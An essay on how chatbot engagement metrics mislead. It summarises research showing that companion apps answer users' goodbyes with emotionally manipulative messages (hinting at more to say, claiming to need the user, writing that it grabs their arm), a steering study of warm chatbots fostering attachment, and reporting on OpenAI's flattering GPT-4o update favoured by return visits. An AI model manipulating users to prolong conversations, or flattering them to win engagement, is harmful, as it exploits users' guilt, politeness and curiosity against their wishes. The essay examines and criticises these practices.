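Chai did not test whether the users who came back were glad they had. It asked for star ratings on 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings were the maximum four stars, which left little room to detect an improvement. The paper is also unfinished in places, with the letter X standing in for some results, and its chatbot is far weaker than current ones.

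### Messages sent after goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which is an unusually clear sign that they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond to these farewells.

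They tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's answer was emotionally manipulative. They collected 200 answers from each app:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish, a wellness app: 0%

The average for the first five is 37.4%, which is the paper's headline figure. With Flourish included, it is about 31%.

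The audit doesn't show why the apps did this. A company might have written such messages deliberately, a model trained on engagement might have learned that they keep people talking, or the model might have been imitating a clingy character from fiction. Chai had published a method for rewarding continued conversation two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps, so that kind of training doesn't explain the differences by itself.

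De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the messages work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

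| How the chatbot answers the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Writes that it is grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered it | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
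| Writes that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative message kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure describes the number of messages better than the time spent. The most effective message, which hinted at one more thing, increased time about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

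Participants also reported how angry, curious or guilty Jessie's answer had made them feel, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. The researchers used these reports to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after each of the five manipulative answers, but it didn't explain the extra time, which suggests that angry participants pushed back in short bursts. Curiosity explained the hint's effect on messages, words and time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

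The finding about anger is less certain than the finding that the messages work, because participants reported their feelings after chatting. Someone who had just told Jessie off might remember being angrier than they had been. The evidence on enjoyment is better. In another experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hint expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they were clearly more curious. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

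An angry message to a chatbot that won't accept a goodbye is the closest chatbot equivalent of an outrage click. One participant answered Jessie's message about needing the user with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Under Chai's simplest rule, Jessie's message would have counted as a success because it got a reply.

Politeness was a more common reason for writing back than anger, however. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. About 43% of these people replied politely, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, with some overlap. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Courtesy is therefore probably a bigger source of misleading messages here than outrage. It has no close equivalent on a feed, where readers don't have to say goodbye before leaving.

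Tracking return visits would expose some of these tactics. People who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to quit the app, so a company that tracked long-term use might learn to avoid such messages. But the hint kept people talking longest without making them any more inclined to quit, although they saw it as manipulative. People were reporting their intentions about an imaginary app, and real users might behave differently.

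### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Attachment takes longer to develop than anger or curiosity. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 had one session and answered questions a month later.

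Kirk and colleagues controlled how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make it warmer, or subtracted to make it colder. They assigned five doses of the vector, from −1 to 1, at random. At positive doses, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At negative doses, it was formal and distant. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

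After each session, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two and stayed steady all month. A company that relied on first impressions to choose between them would therefore overestimate how much people would like the warm version a month later.

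Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster for warmer chatbots. People who had used the warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, while a single session made no clear difference. Both effects were largest at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a dose of 0.28.

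The researchers interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, which Berridge described in rats. The averages fit that interpretation, but people can be sad that something has ended without being drawn back to it. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Return visits would have measured wanting more directly, but the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend, so we can't tell from attendance who wanted to come.

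At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, which was the closest thing to a free choice in the study. After a month, 44% did, and their odds were about twice those of people who had met it once. But the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals in whom the two trends diverged, and found that 23% of participants became sadder about the endings while liking the chatbot less. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependence, because a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were noise, equally likely to go up or down. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters, the figure was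 one in 11.

Using a warm chatbot for four weeks made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. Attachment to a warm chatbot could still keep people coming back for years. Agarwal and colleagues' method for feeds treats a pull to return that lasts for days as a sign of usefulness, so if applied to a chatbot, it could count attachment as usefulness.

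### What OpenAI measures and what it promises

Return visits have influenced which version of ChatGPT people get. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

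According to four employees, the flattering GPT-4o update stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too prone to prolonging conversations. Users' ratings and their daily return visits both favoured the flattering model, so the return visits failed as a check on the ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more, but in either case it was not a sign that someone was doing well.

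OpenAI says it doesn't aim for long sessions. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the same statement says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is firmer about session length: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

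Neither statement comes with data that would let an outsider check it. The best available evidence of practice concerns the number of users rather than the length of sessions:

- In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.
- In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for "better use of user signals". The report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, says that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers and displayed the model's effect on daily users on internal dashboards.
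- In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.
- In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented more frequent use as a sign that people had "deepened" their use.

None of this contradicts the pledge, because a company can ignore session length and still try to get people to open the app every day. OpenAI also told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. At least one later change fits the pledge. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the new default model avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, which should shorten some conversations.

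Return visits do not reliably show that a chatbot is useful. Every evening, one person might check a recipe while another seeks reassurance about the same imagined conspiracy, and both would count as daily users. A pledge not to maximize time spent would not protect the second person if his visits were short.

Advertising gives OpenAI a further reason to want more use. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT ads, so longer and more frequent conversations create more opportunities to charge them. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge on time spent would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. This incentive is a reason to want evidence that OpenAI is keeping the pledge, though it doesn't show that the company has broken it.

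### How an assistant differs from a feed

A chatbot's data are in some ways easier to interpret than a feed's, because people complain directly to the assistant and tell it when they want to stop. A company that reads the messages people send after saying goodbye, instead of counting them, would see that most of these people want to leave.

People also often bring tasks to an assistant, and a company can check the results of some of them. A program, for example, either passes its tests or doesn't, however long the conversation was. But such tasks are a small part of ordinary use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that coding help makes up 4.6% of requests and practical advice 28.1%. Advice has consequences too, but they appear in the chat only if the user comes back and describes them. Work requests, where a colleague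 or customer might catch a mistake, fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests on consumer accounts, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026).

An assistant can also ask what a person wants during the conversation and fit the question to the case. It could ask the woman whether she wants help answering the columnist or help ignoring him, which is more specific than any feed survey. But each question adds a message, so a company that rewarded long conversations would also reward needless questions. People may also answer too kindly. Many of De Freitas and colleagues' participants were polite to a chatbot that was trying to stop them leaving, and they might be just as polite if it asked whether it had been helpful. People would probably answer more frankly on a separate form.

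Engagement with an assistant is also harder to interpret because the assistant writes the content it is judged on. A feed can only rank columns that somebody has written, and the columnist doesn't know when a reader is about to close the app. If training rewards continued conversation, an assistant can write a new provocation for each person just as they try to leave. Misreading engagement therefore changes the content itself as well as its order.

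A chatbot also usually gives one answer at a time, so when the woman replies, the company doesn't know whether she would have preferred a different answer unless it shows her two. The platform where she opened the column at least has a record of the posts she scrolled past.

Memory gives people another reason to return. According to Axios, ChatGPT's default model now draws more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. Someone may keep using an assistant because it already has her documents, even if she thinks another one gives better answers.

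A company could make return visits more informative by sorting them by how the previous conversation ended. The assistant was probably useful if the woman got her reply written on Monday and came back on Thursday with a question about her taxes, but probably not if she came back on Tuesday to correct the same misquotation. This wouldn't help with someone who comes for company, because his conversations have no task to finish.
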